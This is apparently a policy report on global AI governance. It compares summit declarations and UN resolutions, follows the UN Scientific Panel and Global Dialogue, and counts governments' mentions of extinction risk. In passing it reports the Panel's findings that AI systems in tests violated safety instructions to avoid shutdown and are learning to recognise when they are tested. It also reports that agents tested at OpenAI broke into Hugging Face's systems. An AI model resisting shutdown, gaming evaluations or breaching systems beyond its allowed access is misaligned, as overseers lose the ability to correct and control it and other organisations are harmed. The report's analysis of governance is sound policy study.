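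The guest-list explanation fits the overall trend, since the two texts with the most signatories have the weakest wording on risk, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two Seoul texts, which had the same host and came a day apart. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, which contains nothing on severe harm, while 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, which covers it at length. The comparison is imperfect because leaders tend to sign short, general texts and leave the detail to ministers. Still, a group that included Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and Saudi Arabia agreed to strong language about loss of control in the ministers' statement.

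Twenty-six of Bletchley's 28 signatories also endorsed the New Delhi text, and they had not needed its weaker wording in order to sign at Bletchley. If the wider membership caused the change, either the newcomers objected to the stronger wording or the host expected them to. Russia is a plausible objector, given the doubts it raised in the Security Council in 2023.

The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft of the New Delhi declaration that officials sent to member states' delegations on 10 February, nine days before the declaration's date. Its paragraph on security matches the final one word for word, while the list of endorsing countries still reads "A", "B" and "C". So no last-minute dispute in New Delhi removed the risk language. Either the drafters never included it or they took it out in an earlier round, and the draft does not show which.

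American politics may matter more than either explanation suggests. The United States changed administrations between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the new administration refused the Paris text. It then accepted the New Delhi text, with its voluntary measures led by industry. A host that wanted the American signature back had good reason to leave out frontier risk, whatever Kenya or Indonesia thought of it. This is an inference from dates and wording, since the negotiations were private, but it fits the evidence from Seoul and the overlap with Bletchley better than the idea that poorer countries traded away safety.

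The host's agenda explains the additions to the summit texts well. The omissions are probably due more to the wish for many signatories, including the United States. Four summits are too few to be sure, and the host, the guest list and the American government all changed between Seoul and Paris, which makes their effects hard to separate.

### Did the broad signature cost too much?

People worried about catastrophic risk can object that the summits gained signatures by dropping content. The New Delhi declaration was the first summit text that all five permanent members of the Security Council endorsed, but they agreed to nothing on catastrophic risk. Although the declarations are not binding, the loss matters because diplomats reuse agreed wording. A delegation that wants a future text to mention loss of control can cite Bletchley and Seoul. Its opponents can now answer that the newest and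 most widely endorsed agreement omits it.

The usual objection to a small group of states is that it has less legitimacy. The leaders who signed the Seoul Declaration represented Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Britain, the United States and the EU. No country from Africa, Latin America or South Asia took part. The signatories acknowledged that "all states will be affected by the benefits and risks of AI" and promised to include a wide range of others in the conversation.

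The same ten countries and the EU had already met as a smaller group at Bletchley. On the summit's second day they agreed a statement on testing models with companies including Anthropic, Mistral AI and OpenAI (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023). China, India, Kenya and the other countries that had signed the general declaration the day before were not party to it. A government left out of such a group can reasonably suspect that its members will write safety rules to suit themselves. If those rules later limited exports of chips or the release of open models, the excluded government would suffer some of the effects without having had any say.

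The reply is strong for rules that everyone must follow. It is weaker as a defence of the New Delhi text, because a long list of signatories lends legitimacy only to what they agreed. The ninety-odd endorsements give real weight to the claim that all countries should have access to AI, but not to limits on dangerous models, because the text contains no such limits.

The smaller group's record doesn't help the objectors either. The ministers in Seoul agreed on strong language and a date for their thresholds, but the Paris summit passed nine months later without any thresholds. The wording might have led to action if the American election had gone the other way. Instead, it gave states without frontier labs a good sentence to quote but no way to make a company or a great power act on it.

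Only the Bletchley declaration has combined broad support with strong language. Its signatories included the United States, China and states from most regions of the world, and it used the word "catastrophic". But the group was moderate in size, and it signed before any government had risked much. Later hosts could instead pair a broad declaration on access and general principles with a separate statement on severe risk for willing states to sign. The summits have come close to this structure twice, at Bletchley with the testing statement and in Seoul with two texts. Opening the second statement to every government would also answer much of the complaint that the summits are exclusive clubs, though the United States and China, whose signatures matter most, might still not sign.

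### Geneva in 2027, and a summit in Japan

President Guy Parmelin announced in New Delhi that Switzerland was ready to host the next summit, which will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027. The United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028, according to Swissinfo (2026). The Swiss summit's theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and its two priorities are using AI for prosperity and progress and fostering its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will shape the programme as the government's delegate. Preparatory events, called "Road to Geneva", will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society. The government expects to spend nearly six million francs and wants sponsors to have no influence, according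 to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

The word "safe" is back, but it describes the use of AI, whereas the Bletchley text dealt with models that might be dangerous in themselves. The Swiss outline does not mention catastrophic harm or loss of control. But it leaves the framework "sufficiently open to accommodate developments in a rapidly evolving field", and Switzerland signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul Ministerial Statement, so it could propose wording it has already accepted. Switzerland has been clearer about access. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), the Swiss minister Albert Rösti said in July 2026 that the participation of all countries, including developing ones, would be one of the issues Switzerland wanted to stress. The threats he named, on behalf of some forty countries, were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation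 and the weakening of institutions.

Japan also wants to host a summit. On 10 July 2026 Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi told the responsible minister to coordinate quickly with other countries so that Japan could host one early (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *人工知能戦略本部*, 2026). In that speech she mentioned cyberattacks as a new risk but spoke mostly about investment and "trustworthy AI". By November, at a meeting hosted by France, she was also listing loss of control among the security challenges that require countries to work together, and she repeated the plan for a summit, according to the Jiji Press report *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026). She did not sign the meeting's closing document, according to Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026). She gave no date for the Japanese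 summit. Summits are already set for Geneva in June 2027 and the Emirates in 2028, so an early Japanese one would have to fall between them or run as a separate event.

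## Why did the 2024 General Assembly resolutions put access first?

The General Assembly put access ahead of catastrophic risk in 2024, two years before the New Delhi summit did. It adopted its first two resolutions on AI that year. The United States led the first, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (resolution 78/265), and China led the second, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (resolution 78/311).

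| | Resolution 78/265 | Resolution 78/311 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead sponsor | United States | China |
| Subject | Safe AI for sustainable development | Capacity-building |
| Adoption | 21 March 2024, without a vote | 1 July 2024, without a vote |
| Sponsors | 123 (55 on the original draft) | 143 (28 on the original draft) |
| African sponsors | 22 of 54 countries | 39 of 54 countries |
| Scope | Non-military AI only | Non-military AI only |
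| Catastrophic risk or loss of control | No mention | No mention |

### What the Assembly asked for

A UN resolution gives its reasons in a preamble, then sets out what the Assembly wants in numbered operative paragraphs. Both 2024 resolutions open their operative paragraphs with the same promise, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". Safety comes second in the American-led text, where the Assembly resolved to promote safe, secure and trustworthy AI as a way to speed up progress on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's seventeen goals for 2030. It added that the standard of safety should "promote, not hinder" equitable access to the benefits. Governments worried about gatekeeping could later point to that phrase.

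The fourth paragraph of 78/265 lists ways countries should help developing ones: improving connectivity, raising research funding, helping them use data and computing power, and "urgently" mobilising technology transfer and finance. Most of the safety content is in the sixth paragraph, which has seventeen items. Several, such as testing systems before deployment and letting outsiders report flaws and incidents, would be familiar to an AI safety researcher. Others deal with watermarks, bias, privacy, copyright and jobs. The firmest request is in the fifth paragraph, where the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law.

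Resolution 78/311 is narrower. Nearly all of its fifteen operative paragraphs concern capacity-building, including training courses, joint laboratories, policy exchanges and help with national AI strategies. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to report on the particular difficulties developing countries face.

Neither resolution obliges anyone to pay for these measures. Both call for technology transfer only "on mutually agreed terms", and the American ambassador, Linda Thomas-Greenfield, told the Assembly that her government understood this to mean voluntary transfer. The Secretary-General had to write his report "within existing resources". *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), an analysis published for the American Society of International Law, concludes that 78/265 sets goals and principles but does not create rules, a process for drafting a treaty or a governing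 body.

The development language also reflects one commercial dispute, between China and the United States. In 78/265 the Assembly recognised the need for collaboration towards a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". In 78/311 it repeated the phrase but called on the international community to provide such an environment. ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reports that on the day the Assembly adopted 78/311, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked a rule the US Treasury had proposed ten days earlier to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. So for China, access partly meant access to American money and technology, which is a different problem from Zambia's.

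### Why catastrophic risk is missing

Neither resolution uses the words "catastrophic", "existential" or "extinction", or refers to AI systems escaping human control. The Assembly came closest in the preamble of 78/265, where it warned that improper or malicious design and use of AI could deepen inequality, spread discrimination, undermine privacy and raise the risk of accidents and of "compound threats from malicious actors". The text presents these harms as a concern because they could hold back the 2030 goals. "Human oversight" appears once, in an item about reviewing automated decisions that affect individuals. In 78/311 the Assembly mentioned only "potential risks and challenges" and, in a stock UN phrase, called the eradication of poverty the greatest global challenge for sustainable development.

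The sponsors had heard of catastrophic risk. Of the 28 countries that had signed the Bletchley Declaration, 27 sponsored 78/265 less than five months later, and the other, Rwanda, sponsored the Chinese-led text. In a statement on the resolution the day it was adopted, US Vice President Kamala Harris included "catastrophic risks to all of humanity" in a spectrum of dangers. Thomas-Greenfield told the Assembly that AI posed "existential, universal challenges", but her examples were deepfakes in an election year, biased algorithms and disruption to jobs. The summary in UN Press' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good* kept the word "existential", which could easily mislead readers who know the term from debates about extinction.

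The omission most likely results from the choice to treat AI as a development issue. The United States and China both introduced their drafts under an agenda item on following up UN economic and social conferences. Delegates who negotiate under that item mostly work on development, and in a development text it is natural to ask whether a risk slows development.

The need for consensus also favored putting access first. Lederer (2024) reported in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts* that American officials negotiated with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. A line on loss of control would have needed their agreement, and Russia had already voiced doubts about such risks in the Security Council. Because the talks took place in private, it is unclear whether anyone proposed one.

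The lead sponsors also had an interest in leaving out the dangers of the most capable models. Discussing those dangers would have drawn attention to companies in their own countries, whereas a voluntary promise of access required little of the sponsors. This suspicion is weaker for the United States. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 already required developers of powerful models to share safety test results with the government, so his administration was willing to impose duties on its own companies, though it did not use the Assembly to ask for more.

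The resolutions' restriction to civilian AI cannot explain the gap. The preamble of 78/265 defines its subject as systems "in the non-military domain", and the preamble of 78/311 adds that the resolution "does not touch the development or use of artificial intelligence for military purposes". This excluded autonomous weapons, the main worry of many speakers in the Security Council in 2023, and left them to separate resolutions. But civilian companies build the frontier models, and a civilian model could in principle escape control or help a terrorist design a pathogen. The Assembly could have covered both dangers without addressing military AI.

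### Why most states could back both rivals

Of the 123 countries that the UN General Assembly lists as sponsors of the American-led draft, 104 also sponsored the Chinese-led one. Those 104 include the United States and China, so 102 states without frontier labs sponsored both. Among the 102 are seven of the ten elected members that spoke at the first Security Council debate. Of the other three, Ghana and Gabon sponsored only the Chinese-led text, and Mozambique, despite its concern about existential risk, sponsored neither.

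The official record gives few of the states' reasons. The Assembly dealt with resolution 78/265 in a few minutes, at the end of a meeting devoted mainly to racial discrimination, and according to the UN General Assembly's verbatim record only Thomas-Greenfield spoke on the text. Mexico's delegate then tried to explain her country's position, but the Assembly's president stopped her because he had already closed the item. She objected on the record that Mexico had asked to speak in time, but her explanation is not in the record. Lederer's report treated adoption without a vote as the support of all 193 members, although Mexico had wanted to explain its position.

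A week before the adoption, 54 of the sponsors, including India, Kenya, Morocco, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, joined the United States in a statement. The EU's diplomatic service (EEAS) posted it as *Joint Statement on the Proposed UNGA Resolution on Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024). They said that AI's benefits must reach "countries at all levels of development" and named poverty, health, food, climate, energy and education as problems it should help to solve. The word "risk" does not occur in the statement. This is limited evidence about each government, because the United States spoke for all of them.

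Japan's ambassador, Yamazaki, welcomed the resolution's adoption as a sound basis for later international frameworks and hoped it would help close the digital divide, according to the Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *国連総会決議「持続可能な開発のための安全、安心で信頼できるAIシステムに係る機会活用」採択後の山﨑大使ステートメント* (2024). He said AI could speed up development "when risks are properly addressed", without naming the risks. Japan then sponsored the Chinese-led text as well.

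A government that wanted access had no reason to choose between the American and Chinese resolutions. Fu called them complementary, describing the American one as "more general" and his own as about capacity-building. Both were non-binding, and each sponsor had accepted the other's main points. The Chinese-led July text repeats most of the American March text's definition of trustworthy AI but omits the reference to privacy. Bloomberg (2024) described the July resolution as largely symbolic and as part of a tug of war between Beijing and Washington. That contest was useful to countries without labs of their own, because two rich suppliers were competing for their goodwill.

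Zambia was one of only four countries, all African, that sponsored the original drafts of both 2024 resolutions. It also co-hosted a meeting with China on carrying out the second resolution, which UN Web TV lists as the *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation*.

The countries that sponsored only one of the two resolutions seem to have chosen mostly for reasons other than AI policy. Nineteen sponsored only the American-led resolution. Five of them (Guatemala, Haiti, the Marshall Islands, Palau and Paraguay) had diplomatic relations with Taiwan instead of Beijing, and India and the Philippines have territorial disputes with China. The UN General Assembly's list for the Chinese-led draft has 39 sponsors that did not sponsor the American one. As expected, they include Russia, Iran, Cuba, Syria and Venezuela, but nearly half are African states, including Ghana, Rwanda and Chad. Some of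 those governments may have preferred a text that was entirely about capacity-building, but it is impossible to tell from a sponsor list whether that or friendship with China was the reason.

### The 118 countries outside the room

These states wanted more than access. The UN's AI Advisory Body found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were party to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. The seven were the OECD and G20 principles, a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, the drafting group for the Council of Europe's AI convention, and the Bletchley and Seoul summit texts.

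The companion figure, that seven countries were party to all seven, is less informative than it looks because the sample included a G7 statement, which only G7 members could join. The 118 would still be a large number without that statement, and it is more than three fifths of the UN's membership, enough to win most votes in the Assembly.

These governments had reason to demand inclusion for its own sake. A country excluded from negotiations has to live with rules that others write, and it cannot push for stricter safety if it wants that. Better access would not solve this, since a government could receive data centres and training and still have no say over how anyone develops or controls the technology. Both resolutions therefore contain the same phrase about developing countries' "effective, equitable and meaningful participation and representation" in AI governance. Fu made inclusion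 part of his case, calling the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum".

The Advisory Body, whose members served as individuals and not for their governments, also argued on practical grounds that rules must span the globe to prevent a "race to the bottom" on safety and to detect incidents that cross borders. Its members wrote that as the technology spreads, the illusion that any one state or group of states could control it will diminish.

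This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. A criminal group running a freely available model can operate from any country, so a gap anywhere matters. But if the danger is a frontier model that its own developers can't control, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all the companies concerned, and the signatures of 118 more countries would add legitimacy but little direct control.

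The Advisory Body was more candid about access than either resolution. It thought it unrealistic to promise computing power that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get, and instead proposed to "put a floor under the AI divide" through shared resources such as open models and a network of training centres affiliated with the UN.

### The Global Digital Compact and after

Both resolutions anticipated the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation. The Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a longer text, the Pact for the Future. Russia and six other states proposed an amendment on non-interference in domestic affairs. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved to set the amendment aside, and the Assembly agreed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. The dispute was not about AI, but it shows how much African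 governments wanted the package adopted.

In the Compact's section on AI, governments committed to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI governance, and asked for full and equal representation of all countries. They also promised partnerships on training and on access to open models, data and computing power. The Compact turned the Advisory Body's recommendation for a global fund into a request that the Secretary-General develop options for voluntary financing.

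The Compact goes slightly further on risk than the two resolutions. In its introduction, governments acknowledged that emerging technologies create new risks for humanity, some not yet fully known, and that people must keep oversight of technology. A delegation worried about loss of control could build on that sentence. But the sentence covers all emerging technologies, and the AI section does not mention catastrophic harm or systems beyond human control.

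The Assembly's later work on civilian AI kept the same priorities. In July 2025 it adopted a resolution led by Tajikistan on AI and sustainable development in Central Asia, again without a vote. The following month it set up the panel and the dialogue, also by consensus.

The states that had asked for a place in the discussion got one within a year of the Compact. Funding took longer, probably because a seat on a panel costs rich countries much less than computing power. At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Guterres was still appealing for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion.

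## What do the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI give these states?

Governments promised the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact but did not settle the details. The General Assembly then created both in resolution 79/325, which it adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess existing research for governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days where all UN members can discuss AI policy with companies, researchers and civil society.

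The talks in New York took several months, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The hardest question was how much influence governments should have over the experts. Tony Oweke, who negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that his side wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating its members. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides wanted to keep the big technology companies at a distance.

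Developing countries had reason to fear that selection based purely on reputation would favour researchers at rich universities and companies, though their position could look like an attempt to politicise the science.

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) sets out a compromise. The Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people for the panel, and the Assembly appoints them. He must give "due consideration" to governments' nominations and balance the list by region and gender, with at most two members of the same nationality or affiliation. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest.

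The negotiators also narrowed what both bodies may discuss. In the June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), the exclusion of military AI applied only to the resolution. The July draft extended it to all activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text kept that change. The states that had asked the Security Council for limits on autonomous weapons in 2023 would have to pursue them elsewhere.

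Shein (2026), in *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*, reports that the Secretary-General had more than 2,600 candidates from 140 countries to choose from. The United States had let the resolution pass without a vote, but in September 2025 its delegate, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", as Klare (2025) reported in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*.

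Of the panel's 40 members, 36 are nationals of states without frontier labs, and eight of those are African. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a pioneer of deep learning, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. But nationality doesn't show who pays the members, and Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at big American technology companies.

### What delegations asked for in Geneva

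The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Most of the 118 countries that the AI Advisory Body had found to be outside every major AI initiative must have been there.

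López and Tammsaar wrote the summary themselves, so governments did not negotiate it line by line. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the four areas in which they saw views converging:

- AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment is essential.
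- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

Catastrophic risk and loss of control appear in none of the four shared views. The second is mainly about access, which also influences the first. But the list is a poor measure of what individual delegations said, because a request by some governments for limits on frontier models would have been left out if others objected. The co-chairs also wrote that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of AI governance, as quoted in the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026).

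One of the dialogue's four thematic discussions, lasting almost three hours, was about safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Its co-leaders thought that governments already had the means to act (Finlay, 2026, *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*).

Before the meeting, Tammsaar told Kawamori in an interview that access matters so much because developing countries fear AI is moving so fast that they may never catch up once they fall behind (*Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*). People who worry about loss of control also fear a harm that nobody can reverse. Governments that put access first may therefore care just as much about irreversible outcomes, but have a different one in mind.

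The summary's call for institutional capacity also covers both access and safety. A country can use the same skilled staff and domestic computing power to build local services and to test a foreign model before its hospitals or banks depend on it.

The proposed fund for AI capacity-building made little visible progress. The Advisory Body had recommended one in 2024, and Guterres had set a target of $3 billion, but the four areas of convergence include neither a fund nor an amount of money. The Dialogue has no money to distribute. Under resolution 79/325, the UN must staff both bodies within existing resources, and the Assembly only encourages donors to help, for instance by paying for participants from developing countries to travel.

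### What the Panel says about catastrophic risk

The Panel has been much more direct about severe risk. In its preliminary report, published just before the Geneva meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) warned that the gap between fast-improving capabilities and the methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". One danger is that AI lets people with little expertise misuse biotechnology or carry out cyberattacks. The other is that no reliable methods exist for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. In laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid shutdown. Leading models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, so the test results may be misleading.

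According to the report, most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models and depend on systems they cannot inspect or audit. The United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 percent. A ministry that wants a second opinion on a company's claims about its model now has one from scientists the Assembly appointed.

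If governments ever take up Mozambique's idea of a treaty triggered by credible evidence of existential risk, the Panel would be the obvious body to judge that evidence, though nobody has given it the task. But its members warn of an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to decide well but may get it too late. At the report's launch, Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

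On 21 September 2026 the Panel followed with its first thematic brief, a shorter paper on a single subject. The brief covered a breach that summer in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that three conditions for loss of control had come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it.

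The Panel noted that some experts consider human extinction from AI plausible and others think it highly unlikely, and that there is no reliable estimate of the likelihood. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable.

Governments that want limits can quote this for the missing guarantee, and those that oppose limits can quote it for the missing estimate. It is still a change from the Assembly's 2024 resolutions, which do not mention catastrophic risk. Diplomats who raise extinction can now cite a UN body that treats it as an open scientific question, instead of relying on AI companies or campaigners.

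AI failures can cross borders, and no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to recognise every emerging pattern, according to the Panel's web page for the brief *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. A shared system for reporting incidents would therefore work better if states without labs, such as Kenya and Indonesia, took part. The Panel listed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but made no recommendations, because the Assembly had told it not to prescribe policy.

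### Did the Panel study the wrong problem?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel misread the breach. They say the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and the company failed to secure its tests. In their view, calling this "loss of control" makes a company's misconduct look like a technical mystery. They would hold developers liable for the harm, which does not require agreement about extinction risk.

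Liability would appeal to governments that doubt the more extreme scenarios, and the argument about OpenAI's responsibility is sound. The Panel agreed that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. But a company can be careless with an agent that also pursues goals nobody wanted, so the two explanations are compatible. Liability is also hard to use from abroad. If a Californian company's model damaged a bank in Lusaka, the bank would probably need a court with power over the company, and would have to prove what caused the loss. The Panel raised the problems of causation and of losses too large for one firm to pay. Lawsuits come after the harm, so in the worst cases they could help only by deterring companies beforehand.

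A more serious weakness is the Panel's dependence on what others publish. Its mandate is to analyse existing research, and it cannot demand data from a company or examine an unreleased model. For the September brief it drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Poorer states therefore receive independent judgement, but much of the information behind it still comes from the companies. The speed of the work is another weakness. Thematic briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report, as Oweke notes, and the Panel released this one unedited so that leaders gathering in New York would have it.

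### Evidence first, rules later?

Neither body can make rules. The Panel may not prescribe policy, and the UN describes the Dialogue as "not a regulatory or enforcement body". Critics can fairly say that states without labs have gained a good report and a large meeting, but that the companies have not changed what they do.

Defenders reply that governments have to agree on the facts, in a forum that includes everyone, before they can agree on rules. Kawamori quotes Ressa saying that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". Defenders can also cite climate policy, where the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report in 1990, governments signed a framework convention in 1992, and in 1997 they agreed on binding emission targets for rich countries.

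This precedent supports both sides. The climate panel gave small countries a common scientific basis for their demands. But seven years passed between its first report and the first binding targets, and the United States, then the largest emitter, never ratified the treaty that set them. AI is developing faster than that process moved, and one study that the Scientific Panel cites found that the length of certain software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months.

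Member states approve the climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which is slow but makes it awkward for them to reject the findings later. The AI panel's reports need no government approval, and Oweke points out that the resolution does not even specify how the Panel should set its own procedures. The Panel can therefore publish quickly, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

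The defence is convincing where the obstacle is a lack of information. A health ministry that has never tested a frontier model needs to know what such models can do before it can ask for anything sensible. But the American government already has information about its own companies and objects to UN governance of AI in principle, so a better report is unlikely to change its position. The Panel and the Dialogue can still help the other governments agree on what to ask for.

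### Bridgetown and New York

In its second brief, on 22 November 2026, the Panel wrote that countries can gain AI capacity without building frontier models, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). They can use existing systems, adapt openly available models or build narrower ones for particular tasks. A useful language model can be made from an open model, rented computing power and well-chosen local data. The Panel considered investment in data the most reusable kind of investment, and currently the scarcest.

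If that is right, access and safety conflict less than many governments fear, because limits on the most capable models would do little harm to countries that mostly need smaller ones. Much of this depends on whether frontier models raise productivity across a whole economy, which the Panel considers uncertain. If they do, smaller models will look second best. The Panel also suggested that countries taking the other routes could avoid many risks. This holds for errors in systems they run themselves, but those routes would not protect them from someone else's frontier agent breaking into their networks.

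The brief came out a day before the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which Barbados and the UN co-hosted. Guterres wanted participants to discuss a common framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, stressed that countries could use the framework to build their own safety institutions and that it would not be a treaty or regulation. Gill also said that high-income countries have 500 computer security incident response teams and low-income countries have six (Global Issues, *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond*, 2026). The organisers expected about 150 participants, including members of the Panel, and planned a separate roundtable on access. They did not plan to negotiate an outcome but hoped for pledges.

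The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, will have to produce more than a summary. Its co-chairs, the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations in which governments agree "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. The Panel's next annual report will inform the Dialogue, and the common understandings will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. States that want the UN's civilian agenda to include loss of control will have to persuade the others to accept that term, and the American position makes that difficult. At the September review, the Assembly can also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue under their present terms.

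## Why do governments rarely mention extinction?

Speakers for states without frontier labs hardly ever say "extinction" in the Security Council, and they seldom use milder words for the same danger. The evidence is a small count covering the debates of July 2023 and September 2025 and every state that spoke in them except the five permanent members. A state counts if its speaker applied the words "extinction", "existential" or "catastrophic", or the phrase "loss of control", to AI itself. Remarks about AI weapons or wars fought with AI do not count.

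| Debate | States included | Used one of the terms | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | 10 elected members | Mozambique | Ecuador |
| 24 September 2025 | 10 elected members and 11 invited states | Slovenia | South Korea |

Two of the 31 states qualify. Mozambique's speaker used "catastrophic outcomes" and "existential risk", and Slovenia's used "existential threat". No speaker for any of the 31 said "extinction" or "loss of control". Ecuador's ambassador used "existential" about the robotisation of conflict, which does not count under the rule.

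Counting Britain and France, which also have no frontier lab of their own, would add no mentions of existential risk. Counting Russia would add one, because its delegate said in 2025 that a race to build AI without matching safety efforts could "pose an existential risk to humanity's future". He then argued that the Council was poorly suited to the subject.

### What the count misses

The source for 2023 is better than the one for 2025. The 2023 count uses the UN Security Council's official record, which includes translations of speeches given in other languages. The 2025 count relies on a speech-recognition transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), which garbles names. It labels the last speaker as Lithuanian, though he cited a report by Liechtenstein and almost certainly represented Liechtenstein. The transcript also covers only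 the first sitting. United Nations recordings show that the debate continued for about four more hours the next day, and some of those speakers may have used the words.

The Council discussed AI again on 23 September 2026. The count excludes that meeting because counting requires each government's own words, and news reports such as Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) concentrate on what scientists and company heads told the Council.

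A bigger problem is that a speaker's choice of words can be a poor guide to how worried they are. Slovenia's president, Nataša Pirc Musar, said one must agree with the Secretary-General that AI is both an existential threat and a great opportunity. She then turned to how relying on AI too much weakens people's thinking, like an unused muscle. Earlier in the speech she had called AI neither artificial nor intelligent. South Korea's president, Lee Jae-myung, used none of the four terms, but he cited experts' warnings that AI could lead to humanity's "downfall". He expected rampant disinformation, terrorism and cyberattacks if AI were "to escape human control", which is grim but well short of extinction.

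The count includes Slovenia and leaves out South Korea because it is based on vocabulary, even though South Korea expressed more concern about loss of control. Adding South Korea would still give only three of 31 governments, so most governments are silent on the subject, but that doesn't show that the other 28 think the danger is small.

### The General Debate of 2023

In the General Debate, the General Assembly's yearly round of speeches, leaders can speak on any subject, not just peace and security. Guterres told the Assembly in September 2023 that when he raised AI there in 2017, only two other leaders used the term. In 2023 many did, and they disagreed sharply about how dangerous AI was.

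Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, gave one of the strongest warnings. After listing threats to democracy, jobs and computer systems, he said that wars driven by AI were more disturbing still, and that the even greater threat was that "self-taught machines could eventually control humans". He wanted the leading nations to deal with these dangers quickly and together, despite their competition. He said Israel was already one of the handful of countries leading AI development, so he spoke as an insider.

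Britain's deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the Assembly that the main risks of frontier AI would come from "misuse, misadventure, or misalignment with human objectives". He pointed out that AI companies openly aimed to build superintelligence. But he did not believe that anyone could "hold back the tide", and wanted governments to develop safeguards alongside the technology.

Malta's speaker took the opposite view of the danger. He complained about headlines "about the machines taking over" and asked leaders to put AI to public use and not to fear it "as a coming catastrophe". Yet his proposals differed little from those of Netanyahu and Dowden. All three wanted more international cooperation on AI, and none asked anyone to slow down.

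Most leaders who raised AI worried about nearer-term problems than extinction. Italy's Giorgia Meloni feared that machines would replace human intellect as they had replaced physical labour, with devastating effects on jobs. Nepal's prime minister wanted multilateral regulation to prevent misuse. Spain's prime minister offered to host a future international AI agency.

Netanyahu's passage on AI used none of the four counted terms, although he described machines ruling people more plainly than anyone in the table.

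### Why the word is costly

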